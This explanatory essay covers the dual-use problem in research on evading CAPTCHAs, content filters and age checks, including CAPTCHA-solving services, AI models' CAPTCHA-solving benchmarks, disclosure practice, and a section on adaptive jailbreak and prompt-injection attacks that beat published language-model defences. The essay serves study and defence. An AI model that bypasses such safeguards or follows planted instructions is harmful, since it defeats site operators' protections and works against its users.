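# Defeating CAPTCHAs, content filters and age checks: the dual-use problem in research on classifier evasion

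## What are these systems, and what counts as defeating one?

CAPTCHAs, content filters and age checks are automated gates on the internet. A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Websites use it to keep out bots, which are programs that act without a person at the keyboard. A content filter blocks or flags text, images or requests to an AI model based on what they contain. An age check, which regulators call age assurance, establishes a user's age or age range through methods such as checking a passport or estimating age from a photo of the user's face. Most of these gates rely on a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes such as human or bot, allowed or banned, and adult or child.

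Each of these systems also faces people who would benefit from a wrong decision. Researchers call it evasion when someone gets a classifier to pass an input it was built to stop. Security researchers practise evasion too, because it is the most direct way to find out where a classifier fails. The tools they build are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for protection or for harm.

### Who wants to get through

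A shop that sells concert tickets online may put a CAPTCHA on its order page to check that each buyer is a person. Without it, a reseller's program could pass as several hundred people and order several hundred tickets in the first minute. Similar tests protect free email accounts, online polls and login pages. In 2003 von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA*, described an automated test that humans can pass and current programs cannot, and added that any program with high success at it could help solve an open problem in artificial intelligence. The test's security therefore depended on what AI could not yet do. The best-known early versions asked users to type out distorted words. A newer one, Google's *reCAPTCHA v3*, sets no puzzle and scores the way a visitor interacts with the site.

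A content filter scores what users post. If someone types a threat under a stranger's holiday photo, the platform uses the score to decide whether to hide the comment, send it to a moderator or leave it up. This protects the stranger and the platform's reputation. The person who wrote the threat wants it to be seen. Spammers and fraudsters want their posts seen too, usually to make money. AI companies put similar filters around their models to stop harmful requests, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes these protections themselves as a new target for attack.

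When a 15-year-old in Britain opens a pornography site, an age check may ask for a selfie. Software estimates the visitor's age from the picture, without identifying the person, and the site grants or refuses access based on the estimate. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, counted over 69 million completed checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. In an Ofcom survey of people who use online pornography, 96% of those who had ways of bypassing the checks had concerns about their personal data. So besides teenagers, the people who get round an age check may well include adults who are allowed to use the site but would rather not share a photo of their face or their passport.

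The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment of current methods, contrasts age checks that shut minors out with those that only give them safer settings, such as no notifications at night. Minors have more reason to evade the first kind.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The three gates work in much the same way. A classifier turns an input into a score, and the operator compares that score with a threshold to make a decision. reCAPTCHA v3 scores a visitor's behaviour on a site from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0 (very likely a good interaction), with a default threshold of 0.5. The site's owner decides how to respond. Google suggests asking for a second proof of identity when a login scores low, and sending risky comments to moderation. In facial age estimation, the score is an age in years, and the threshold is 18 or, to allow a margin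 for error, a higher "challenge age". A content filter typically produces something like a probability that a post breaks a rule.

Some age checks do almost nothing between input and decision. With a tick box labelled "I am over 18", the site accepts the user's answer without estimating whether it is true.

Such a gate can make two types of error. A false accept lets through something the gate should have stopped, such as a bot, a banned post or a child, while a false reject wrongly stops a person, a harmless post or an adult. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous here because their meaning depends on what the classifier is looking for. Ofcom uses "false positive" for a child whom an age check classifies as an adult, which is a false accept, but in content moderation the term usually refers to the false reject of a harmless post.

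The two errors are linked because the scores of the two groups overlap. Some 17-year-olds look older than some 22-year-olds, some people click through a web page as fast as a program, and banter between friends can read like abuse. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, some cases will fall on the wrong side. A stricter threshold lets through fewer of the wrong inputs but turns away more of the right ones. Only a classifier that separates the groups better, or a further check on doubtful cases, can reduce both errors.

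When abuse is rare, even a filter with low error rates can block mostly harmless posts. Suppose that users write 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 are abusive, and that the filter misses 10% of the abusive posts and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It catches 900 abusive posts, but because there are 999,000 harmless ones, it also blocks 9,990 of those. Only about 8% of the 10,890 blocked posts are abusive.

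Now suppose the operator moves the threshold. The middle row below is the filter just described, and the other two rows show the same classifier at other settings, also invented but plausible. The looser setting misses 30% of abuse and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless posts, while the stricter one misses 5% and wrongly blocks 3%.

| Setting | Abusive posts caught | Abusive posts missed | Harmless posts blocked | Share of blocked posts that are abusive |
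|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Stricter | 950 | 50 | 29,970 | 3% |

Going from the middle setting to the stricter one catches 50 more abusive posts but blocks 19,980 more harmless ones, about 400 for each extra catch. A defender who learns of a successful attack therefore cannot simply make the filter stricter, because most of the extra posts it blocked would come from honest users, who far outnumber abusive ones.

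One abusive post in a thousand is a realistic figure for a large platform. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, bullying and harassment stood at 0.07 to 0.08% on Facebook in early 2025 and violent content at about 0.09%, though the match is rough because Meta, Facebook's owner, counts views rather than posts. Only 8% of the blocked posts in the example were abusive, whereas Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of removals that were correct at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. To reach 91% while still catching 900 abusive posts, the filter in the example could wrongly block only about 90 harmless ones, not 9,990. Meta's figure covers its enforcement as a whole, not one filter at one setting, and doesn't measure how much abuse stayed up. Even a 9% error rate means nine million mistakes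 in every hundred million removals.

Meta has also publicly raised a threshold. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before they took anything down. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation* quotes him calling this "a trade-off" in which Meta would catch less bad material but remove fewer innocent people's posts by accident. The first figures afterwards were consistent with this trade-off. Engadget reported Meta as saying that its moderation mistakes had halved, while violent content, bullying and harassment rose on Facebook. Meta had rewritten some of its rules in the same months, though, so the threshold alone may not explain the change.

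### Three ways past a check

All of these errors can happen without an attacker. A 17-year-old who looks older can pass a selfie check with an honest photo. People who deliberately try to defeat these systems have three quite different routes, and only one involves fooling a classifier.

Fooling the classifier, which is evasion in the strict sense, means changing the input until its score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The reseller's program behaves enough like a human buyer to pass, the abusive writer rewords the threat, or the teenager wears a disguise to look older.

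Another way to defeat a check is to have someone else pass it. Paid services solve CAPTCHAs for customers, some with software and some with human workers. A parent or older sibling can complete an age check and hand back the phone. When a human does the work, the classifier correctly identifies a human or an adult, but the check still fails because it relies on theDESIGN assumption that the person who passes it is also the person who gets access. Content filters have no close counterpart to this, because they classify the post rather than its sender.

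People can also avoid the check, so that the classifier never receives an input from them. They can pick another site that has no check, share an account that an adult has already verified, or use a VPN (a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in a country where the rule does not apply).

Regulators use a broader definition. Ofcom defines circumvention as passing an age gate without confirming one's age, for example by using a VPN, misstating one's age or using another person's credentials. Circumvention figures can therefore be much higher than figures for classifier evasion. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 British children aged 11 to 17 commissioned by the UK government, found that 39% had got round an age check at least once. That figure includes tick boxes and date-of-birth forms, which don't use classifiers.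 Among children who had pretended to be someone older, giving a false date of birth was the most common method.

The survey's other answers are consistent with this. About 37% of all the children had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check, and 10% had got past a check by using settings or tools to change their apparent location. About 24% had pretended to be someone else. Of that group, 11% had used a parent's or relative's identity details, and 6% had used altered images or a disguise. That 6% is between one and two in every hundred of all the children surveyed, and it is the survey's closest measure of evasion proper. Children may not report such things accurately, and most had never had the chance to fool facial age estimation because only 26% had ever encountered it.

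These differences matter for defence, since a more accurate classifier closes only one of the three routes. The Knight-Georgetown assessment rates each method for baseline accuracy, meaning how well it works when nobody tries to cheat, and for resistance to circumvention. Both ratings are needed because a method can be accurate and still easy to get round. Bank records have high baseline accuracy because banks already know their customers, but a child with access to an adult's account can easily get past them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute concludes that all age assurance systems are vulnerable to circumvention. That is surely right, but it is a weak claim, since it covers both a check that one child in a thousand gets round and one that half of them do.

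### What an attacker knows

How hard a classifier is to fool depends a good deal on how much the attacker knows about it. NIST distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the model's design and its internal settings. This lets the attacker calculate which small change to an input will move the classifier's score most. Few outsiders know this much, but testers assume an attacker does to see how the system would fare in the worst case.

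A black-box attacker knows nothing about the system's internals and can only submit inputs and see what comes back. If the system returns its score, the attacker can tell whether each change helped. If it returns only pass or fail, the attacker has to find the boundary by trial and error. Even so, NIST reports that recent techniques can fool classifiers with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its settings. An attacker without access can also develop an attack against a substitute model and use it on the real target, since different models often share weaknesses.

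Operators can therefore make evasion harder by revealing less. Google advises site owners to act on a low reCAPTCHA score behind the scenes instead of blocking the visitor. Whether or not Google intends it, this makes it hard for whoever runs a bot to tell whether the bot has passed. According to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*, reCAPTCHA has 11 score levels, but customers see only four of them until their account has gone through a security review. The inventors of the CAPTCHA took the opposite view. The P stands for "public" because the code and data were to be open to all, and the test was supposed to hold against someone who knew exactly how it worked.

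What attackers know at the outset matters, but they also learn. An adaptive attacker knows or finds out what the defence is and changes method to suit. A spammer without inside access can adapt by seeing which messages disappear and rewriting the next batch accordingly. Tests of new defences have often left out adaptive attackers, and NIST describes a history of published defences that looked sound against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. A claim that a filter stops 99% of attacks means little unless the reader knows whether the attackers had a chance to respond to it.

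Attackers outside the laboratory often use much simpler methods than the research literature assumes. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks and fraudulently claim unemployment benefits, using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. That figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. NIST also describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that thieves use to collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 that someone had altered to evade it. The alterations were simple image edits such as cropping and blurring, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in research papers. Because all 100 came from the samples marked as uncertain, the study doesn't show how many altered pages the detector had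 confidently passed.

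## Why does the same tool serve both attackers and testers?

A company that knows of no failures in its content filter over the past year can't conclude that the filter is strong. Nobody may have attacked it seriously, or somebody may have done so without the company noticing. To find out, someone has to try to get banned material through. If a tester succeeds, the same input would work for a spammer, because the classifier scores the input regardless of why it was sent.

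### Why a test needs evasions that work

Failed attacks are weaker evidence of a filter's security than they look. Suppose a tester tries 300 attacks on a filter and all of them fail. If each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The tester can be fairly confident that attacks like these succeed less than 1% of the time. But an adaptive attacker will move on to other approaches, and the 300 failures are little evidence about approaches that nobody tried.

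*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, the AI systems that generate text. Some aim to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce material its developer has ruled out. Others aim to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads, so that it works against its user. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

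On one benchmark, a standard set of known attacks succeeded against two of the defences as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The defences were the same in both tests, so the low figure mostly reflected the choice of attacks. Human contestants also beat both defences in an online competition with over 500 participants, finding 265 successful attacks against one and 178 against the other.

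Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and asked whether each defence could be broken rather than how hard it would be to break. So a 90% success rate in their tests doesn't mean that 90% of attempts by ordinary users would work. Their complaint about fixed attacks is common, though. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's Gemini models, warns that tests with fixed attacks can overstate security. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that the inventors of several defences had called them effective after trying only some of the known attacks.

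One working evasion refutes the claim that nothing gets through, but no number of failed attempts can prove that claim. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) notes that defensive claims are "implicitly universal", whereas an attack claim only has to be true once. The paper also points out that an attack can count as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, so a tester who finds an evasion in the laboratory still has to show that it matters in use. After a repair, the tester needs the evasion again to check that it no longer works.

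### From a failure rate to a paid service

People who argue about releasing "the tool" often mean different things by it. At one extreme, they mean only a published success rate. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, reported that their software passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. A site owner who reads this learns that the picture puzzles may not stop a determined bot. An attacker learns that an attack would probably work, but can't learn how to carry one out from the figure alone.

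A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with known answers, such as HateCheck, a collection of test posts for hate-speech filters. It lets a defender compare two versions of a system on the same inputs. It also lets an attacker practise without the operator seeing the failed attempts. Sivakorn and Gottlieb collected 1,000 puzzles, labelled them by hand and used them to choose and adjust their software before trying it on the live service. A spammer could use the same collection to do this.

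Examples that have already fooled a system are directly useful to both attackers and testers. A filter's owner can use a list of wordings that got past it to reproduce the failure, block those wordings and check the repair. Until the owner blocks them, anyone else with the list can use the same wordings. But blocking the listed examples may not achieve much. One of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had been tuned against earlier attacks, and their new attacks still beat it 96 to 98% of the time.

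A trained solver produces answers to puzzles it wasn't trained on. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) released one called Halligan, together with an offline benchmark of 26 CAPTCHA types. They suggest that website owners could use it to test new puzzles, but warn that others could use it for spam, mass registration and scraping (copying data from websites in bulk).

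The services at the far end pass CAPTCHAs for paying customers, and many use human workers. *C-FRAME*, by Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, reports a price of about $1 to $4 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, compared with about $2 per 1,000 for the simpler text puzzles of 2010. Customers need no technical understanding of how to beat the test. Defenders can learn from these services only by watching them. Nguyen and colleagues built a system that posed as workers on two of the services, and in 92 days it recorded 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 websites. About 60% targeted Twitter, mostly to create bot accounts. Others were attempts to get concert tickets or visa appointments.

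The table compares the five levels. The response times in the last column are rough estimates, not measurements.

| What someone releases or sells | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains | How quickly a defender could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported failure rate | A warning, and a sense of how urgent the problem is | Confidence that an attack can work | Weeks or months, since the cause still has to be found |
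| Benchmark | A fair comparison between versions or products | Private practice | Days to retest a system, longer to improve it |
| Examples that fooled the system | A failure to reproduce, and a check on the repair | Inputs to reuse until someone blocks them | Hours or days for the exact inputs, much longer for variations |
| Trained solver | A way to test new designs before launch | Fresh evasions in bulk, with modest skill | Days or weeks to change the puzzle, and the solver may cope with the change |
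| Service run for customers | Evidence about prices and targets, if someone investigates | Evasion for anyone who can pay | A day to close a known account, but the service may last for years |

Moving down the table, the benefits to defenders and attackers grow at different rates. The examples give a defender most of what they need to repair a known fault. A solver adds something for designers who keep launching new puzzles, and a public service adds very little. For attackers, each step removes more of the work. This suggests that the case for openness is strongest at the top of the table and weakens further down, although a solver shared privately with the system's owner can help that owner as much as a public one.

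Services are also hard to get rid of. Nguyen and colleagues found two platforms still operating that had appeared in a 2010 study of the trade. TechRadar's *This cybercrime group claims it can help hackers beat CAPTCHA locks* reports that a group with about 15 years in the software business, some of it legitimate, was selling a CAPTCHA-beating tool for $70.

### AkiraBot

*AkiraBot*, a report that the security company SentinelOne published in April 2025, describes a spam program of the same name whose operator relied partly on several outside solving services to get past CAPTCHAs. The program filled the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites with advertisements for a dubious service that promised better search rankings. An OpenAI model wrote a slightly different message for each site, which probably made the messages harder for spam filters to catch.

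SentinelOne found that the program had targeted more than 420,000 web domains since September 2024 and successfully spammed at least 80,000 of them, a success rate of at least 19%. The true rate may be much higher, because logs from January 2025 listed only about 11,000 failures.

The scheme's economics help explain why someone would run it. According to 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web With SEO Spam*, the advertised scheme cost its customers about $30 a month. At the prices Nguyen and colleagues found, one paid solve for each of the 420,000 domains would have cost between $420 and $1,680. The first month's fees from 14 to 56 customers would have covered that. The operator had other costs, but CAPTCHAs added little to them.

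After SentinelOne shared its findings, OpenAI responded, though the CAPTCHAs that failed were not its own. It disabled the API key, the code that gave the program access to its models, and said it would disable any associated assets it found. This stopped the program from generating new text with that key, but it did not affect the CAPTCHA-solving services. SentinelOne published the advertised web addresses so that site owners could block messages containing them, and it expected the campaign to keep evolving.

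### Does publishing a weakness help defenders or attackers more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) base their argument about publishing AI research on whether attackers would have found a method anyway and whether defenders can use the finding. AkiraBot's operator, for example, did not need an academic paper because he or she could buy CAPTCHA solving.

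Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a 2019 dispute over the language model GPT-2. OpenAI had held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such a model regardless, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy was no protection. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that such arguments often hold for software flaws, but they attribute this to how software is fixed. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users.

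Other weaknesses are expensive to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. There was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, which people find useful, and owners would have had to change their locks building by building. Publication warned the owners, but most of them had no inexpensive way to respond.

A paper adds little for attackers who could have made the discovery themselves or who couldn't apply it. It helps most those who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe describe as being in a "Goldilocks zone". Who is in that zone depends on what the researchers release. A new insight helps skilled attackers most, while code helps less skilled ones and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train their own.

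Researchers sometimes defend publication by saying that another team would soon have published the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right, since otherwise every team could use the others as an excuse. They tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of AI cases, publication will do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They consider only security, and accept that the wider benefits of open science could still justify publication.

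Publishing the reCAPTCHA result is fairly easy to justify under this argument. Google runs the service centrally, so it can change the puzzles everywhere without asking millions of site owners to install anything. Teoh and colleagues note that vendors can switch to new puzzles at very low cost, and even small changes can help for a while. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that visual distractions cut Halligan's solve rate by 15 to 50 percentage points. But picture puzzles assume that software can't recognise everyday objects, and no patch will make that true again. The more lasting benefit is that site owners can stop relying on a picture puzzle as their only protection.

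Attackers learned little from the paper that they couldn't already buy. It would mainly help people who could set up free software on a laptop but wouldn't pay a few dollars per 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs. Some such people probably exist, but few of them can be serious spammers. Publishing the failure rate therefore looks justified. Publishing a finished program for attacking the live service would be harder to defend, because site owners can act on the warning without it.

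The 12 broken defences are a harder case. Not all of them are classifiers, since some only add instructions to the model or retrain it, but they try to stop the same inputs as a content filter. Defenders have no patch to install, but they can avoid relying on a defence that has failed and test its replacement more severely. This particularly helps a small company that might otherwise have trusted a reported attack success rate near zero. The largest AI companies had less to learn from the publication, because researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had helped to write it.

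Skilled attackers also had less to learn. Nasr and colleagues describe their methods as careful adaptations of existing ideas, and the competition showed that people could find successful attacks by trial and error. The paper prints a few successful attacks, which someone with less skill could copy or vary. That risk has to be weighed against their value to readers who want to understand the failures. The stakes also vary more than with CAPTCHAs, since a successful jailbreak may yield anything from an insult to instructions for a weapon. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that greater potential harm magnifies the effect of publication, whether good or bad, so the argument for publishing a failure rate doesn't automatically extend to publishing every prompt behind it.

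### What researchers disclose and what they hold back

Researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The standard practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before the details become public. Vendors need that time because attackers can act quickly. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure.

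Lent and colleagues also checked how often researchers who attack or defend language systems follow this practice. In 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024, they found no clear statement that anyone had privately warned a vendor. Some authors may have done so without mentioning it. Many had experimented on older models, where a warning would have been less urgent, or on models they had trained themselves, which had no vendor to warn. But papers on newer commercial models didn't mention private disclosure either. About half of the 80 papers didn't discuss ethics at all.

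Of the same 80 papers, 36% had no usable public code. Lent and colleagues count this as a failing, because defenders must rebuild an attack before they can test against it, and attackers may rebuild it first. It is hard to tell which authors withheld code to prevent misuse and which never got round to posting it.

Research on AI agents for hacking, a neighbouring field, shows a similar pattern. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on such agents and found that half released their code or prompts and half withheld them. Only three papers reported contacting the company behind the model. Authors who withheld material usually took no other concrete precaution, and they were less likely than those who released it to offer defenders even general advice.

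Recent studies of CAPTCHAs and AI safeguards have drawn the line in different places:

- Sivakorn and Gottlieb told Google on September 6, 2026, the month in which their paper appeared. They withheld the program that attacks live websites, but released the labelled puzzles and a plain-language prompt with which an AI assistant can solve them.
- *COGNITION* (2025), another CAPTCHA study, released what readers need to check its results and left out the software for automating attacks on live services.
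- Teoh and colleagues released the solver itself. In the tests that they prepared for reviewers, it ran only against their offline benchmark.
- *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how AI models' safeguards hold up over long conversations, withheld the successful prompts but offered materials to researchers on request. Its author told no vendor, on the grounds that the general methods were already public.

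The prompt that Sivakorn and Gottlieb released is the most debatable item on this list. They argue that a prompt of this kind reduces the skill an attacker needs to almost zero. In their tests, their prompt took 38 to 84 seconds per puzzle on average, and many live sessions expired before it could finish. This slowness limits the immediate harm, but a faster model would remove that safeguard without any further work by the attacker.

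Withholding code may also delay attackers less than it once did. Sivakorn and Gottlieb produced their attack software with the help of an AI coding assistant. If an assistant can turn a description into a working program, publishing a detailed method is close to releasing the code. Withholding live automation still makes misuse less convenient, but researchers who want to rely on this precaution may need to withhold some of the explanation too.

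Delaying a release has a similar limit. While OpenAI was still holding back the larger versions of GPT-2, two master's students built and published their own, partly to show that a malicious actor could do the same. A delay helps if defenders use the time and few others can reproduce the work. A month's notice could be valuable to a CAPTCHA vendor with a new puzzle nearly ready, but it would do much less for a defence with no known repair.

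### People with good reasons to get through

Many people who are neither attackers nor testers also want to get past a check, because it has wrongly stopped them. Blind people are the clearest case. *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (accessibilite.public.lu, 2025), a page on the Luxembourg government's accessibility site, reports that CAPTCHAs came first among the problems that screen-reader users named in a survey by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation. Screen readers speak a page's contents aloud, which doesn't help with a grid of unlabelled photographs.

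Audio alternatives exist, but up to 50% of people give up on them, according to United Nations University's *CAPTCHAs Losing Ground to AI*. Those who finish need 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for a visual puzzle. For a blind person who wants to open an email account, a solver provides the same help as a sighted friend. The classifier's operator wanted to let people in, so the solver is correcting a false rejection.

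Replacing puzzles with behaviour scores doesn't help everyone. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) warns that people without a convincing browsing history could be locked out of vital services. Pixel Envy's *The CAPTCHA Is Changing and, for Many, Increasingly Invisible* suggests that people who block tracking to protect their data probably see more puzzles than others, because the system treats them as suspicious.

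Content filters also produce false rejects, as Meta's figures show. Someone whose harmless joke was removed may change a word and repost it. Spammers use the same technique, but in this case the filter should have allowed the original post.

Censorship is different because the filter may be working as intended. When a government makes a platform remove criticism of its leaders, a user who disguises that criticism is evading the classifier, but is right to do so if people are entitled to criticise their government. The argument for publishing evasion methods, that defenders can study and block them, also reverses here. The defender is the censor, so publication may hurt the people the method was meant to help.

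Researchers sometimes need to get past a check to study what lies behind it. Criminals put CAPTCHAs in front of phishing pages to keep security scanners out, and Teoh and colleagues propose using their solver to reveal such pages. Ousat examined how to build a solver for text CAPTCHAs into the automated scanners that researchers use to study websites. An auditor studying how a platform treats new users may face the same obstacle, because a test that stops a spammer from opening 500 accounts will also stop a researcher who needs 50.

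A tool released for legitimate users is also available to attackers. Websites added audio CAPTCHAs for people who couldn't see the puzzles, for example, but OZeWAI's *Accessibility issues of CAPTCHA* recounts that bots could easily interpret them too. A blind user needs a CAPTCHA-solving program to work once, while a spammer can run the same program thousands of times a day.

This is a good argument for helping people without a public solver where possible. A website can offer blind users another way to get access, a platform can give auditors permission and test accounts, and a wrongly flagged user can appeal. None of these options will help someone whose government controls the filter, and a scheme that asks for proof of identity could put that person in danger.

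The reply also relies on the assumption that keeping the tool private would keep it from attackers. That may be true for a while with an age check or a new content filter, but it mostly isn't with CAPTCHAs. A spammer can pay less than half a cent to have a CAPTCHA solved, so withholding a free solver hardly slows the spammer down, while the blind user still can't open an email account.

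## Do CAPTCHAs still keep automated software out?

CAPTCHAs still stop simple programs and some AI agents, but not an attacker who will pay a fraction of a cent to get through. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) bought solutions from seven commercial services, and each service got past Google's reCAPTCHA v2 in all of its 100 trials. In 2025 the best AI models failed around half of the puzzles that researchers gave them, but by late 2026 the strongest could solve most ordinary puzzles. Researchers were then designing new puzzles to find some that people could still solve clearly better than software.

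### From a test of AI to a small fee

In 2003 von Ahn and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA is useful whether or not it is beaten, because either it keeps bots out or whoever beats it has advanced AI. Software now reads distorted letters and recognises traffic lights with ease. That progress has benefited researchers, but it doesn't help website owners keep bots off their sign-up pages.

The bargain also did not cover attackers who hire people to solve CAPTCHAs. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama and colleagues studied the services that sell solutions and argued that a CAPTCHA should be judged by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects. At $2 per 1,000 solutions, a spammer who earns $1 from every 1,000 posts would lose money, but the expense would be negligible for a ticket reseller who makes $20 on each ticket. So a CAPTCHA that anyone can pay to pass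 may still be worth having, because it makes abuse slightly more expensive.

By 2023, bots were generally faster and more accurate than people at solving many CAPTCHAs. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles and colleagues had 1,400 participants solve a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with published figures for bots. But researchers had built most of those bots for one type of puzzle each, so a vendor could defeat them by switching to another type.

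### What could AI models solve in 2025?

General-purpose AI models weakened that defence. In 2025, Teoh and colleagues released Halligan, a solver they tested on commercial CAPTCHA puzzles it had not been trained on. It solved 1,577 of 2,600 challenges, or 60.7%, across 26 types. It took a median of 4.5 seconds to work out an answer and 6.3 seconds to enter it, which is within the range for people. Teoh and colleagues classed 27% of the failures as near misses, such as a single wrong character or a slider a few pixels out of place.

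Halligan also ran for 30 days on puzzles that were reaching human solving services, and it solved 70.6% of them. These puzzles presumably came from sites that attackers wanted to get into, so the benchmark doesn't seem to have exaggerated the threat. Halligan relied partly on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) later compared systems on the same benchmark and found that Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the highest average, ahead of Halligan.

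Other tests from 2025 gave lower figures. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) put 225 puzzles of 20 types on interactive web pages. People solved 93.3% of them, while the best AI agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) has since reported a higher score, 55.6%, for a newer model, Seed-2.0-Pro.

*COGNITION* used the same collection, after correcting some errors and removing two puzzle types. It tested seven models, counting two settings of GPT-5.1 separately, and showed them the puzzles as stored images instead of live pages. With the original instructions, the models solved an average of 42.3% of the puzzles on the first attempt. With clearer instructions, the highest score was GPT-5's 60.7%.

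Success rates varied widely by CAPTCHA type. On average, models solved 11 of the 18 types more than 40% of the time, including matching pictures and picking out animals. They solved six types less than 20% of the time, such as clicking icons in a given order, placing a dot at an exact position and adding up dice. GPT-5's score on rotation puzzles, one of those six types, rose from 0% to 50% between two of the study's experiments.

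*COGNITION* also estimated costs. For the easier types, GPT-5 typically needed tens of seconds per puzzle and less than 10 cents per success, while the hard types cost 10 to 100 times as much. The paper calls the cost of the easier types similar to that of human solving, which it prices at 0.5 to 2 cents. That price looks too high, because Ousat and colleagues found services charging $0.10 to $5.00 per 1,000 solutions, or 0.01 to 0.5 cents each. An attacker paying several cents per puzzle for a leading AI model in 2025 would have saved money by using a solving service.

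In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which CAPTCHAs an AI agent would meet on the web. They explored the login and registration pages of 10,000 popular websites, found CAPTCHAs on 2,095 of them and weighted each type by estimated traffic. Two kinds of picture grid made up about 71% of encounters. On 1,000 puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best weighted score of the general-purpose models, 40.2%. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on CAPTCHAs scored 49.6%, and they don't plan to release it.

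On grids of 16 squares, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 14.7% of puzzles outright, but scored 70 out of 100 on a measure that gave credit for partly correct answers. Because one wrong square fails the whole puzzle, a small improvement in accuracy per square can turn a low pass rate into a high one. For example, if a model judged each square correctly 89% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass about 15% of puzzles. At 95% per square it would pass 44%, and at 98% it would pass 72%.

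### How do newer models compare?

In *HLL* (June 2026), Song, Su and colleagues tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, including distorted text, sliders, jigsaws and picture selection. On clean pages, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 73.8% and GPT-5.4 with 70.0%. The weakest model solved 9.4%. Results varied widely even between models from the same company, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solving only 35.4%.

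Claude Opus 4.6's score fell to 79.2% when the page contained distracting material, and to 62.0% on harder versions of five puzzle types. In another test, the researchers accepted a correct answer only if the model's clicks and drags also followed their rules for a plausible solving process. On the eight puzzle types with such rules, Claude's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, at 45.0%. The rules were the researchers' own, so these results don't show how often a commercial service would have detected the same behaviour.

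By November 2026, Ding, Zhai and colleagues considered the existing CAPTCHA benchmarks largely solved. Their paper *TuringSpace* (2026) presents 125 new tasks that require an understanding of three-dimensional space, such as moving a sofa round a corner or tracking objects across frames. Three human players solved 94.1%, taking 33.1 seconds on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 57.9%.

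The human figure may slightly overstate how well people do, because the players were three of the paper's authors, although they had taken no part in building or reviewing the tasks. The figure for GPT-6 Astra may understate what the model can do, because the researchers ran it at medium reasoning effort. With more effort, it solved 83.2% of the puzzles in one of the three sets.

The table compares the main results. The percentages come from different puzzles and conditions, so the differences between rows don't measure progress in AI alone.

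| Study | Test | Best AI result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
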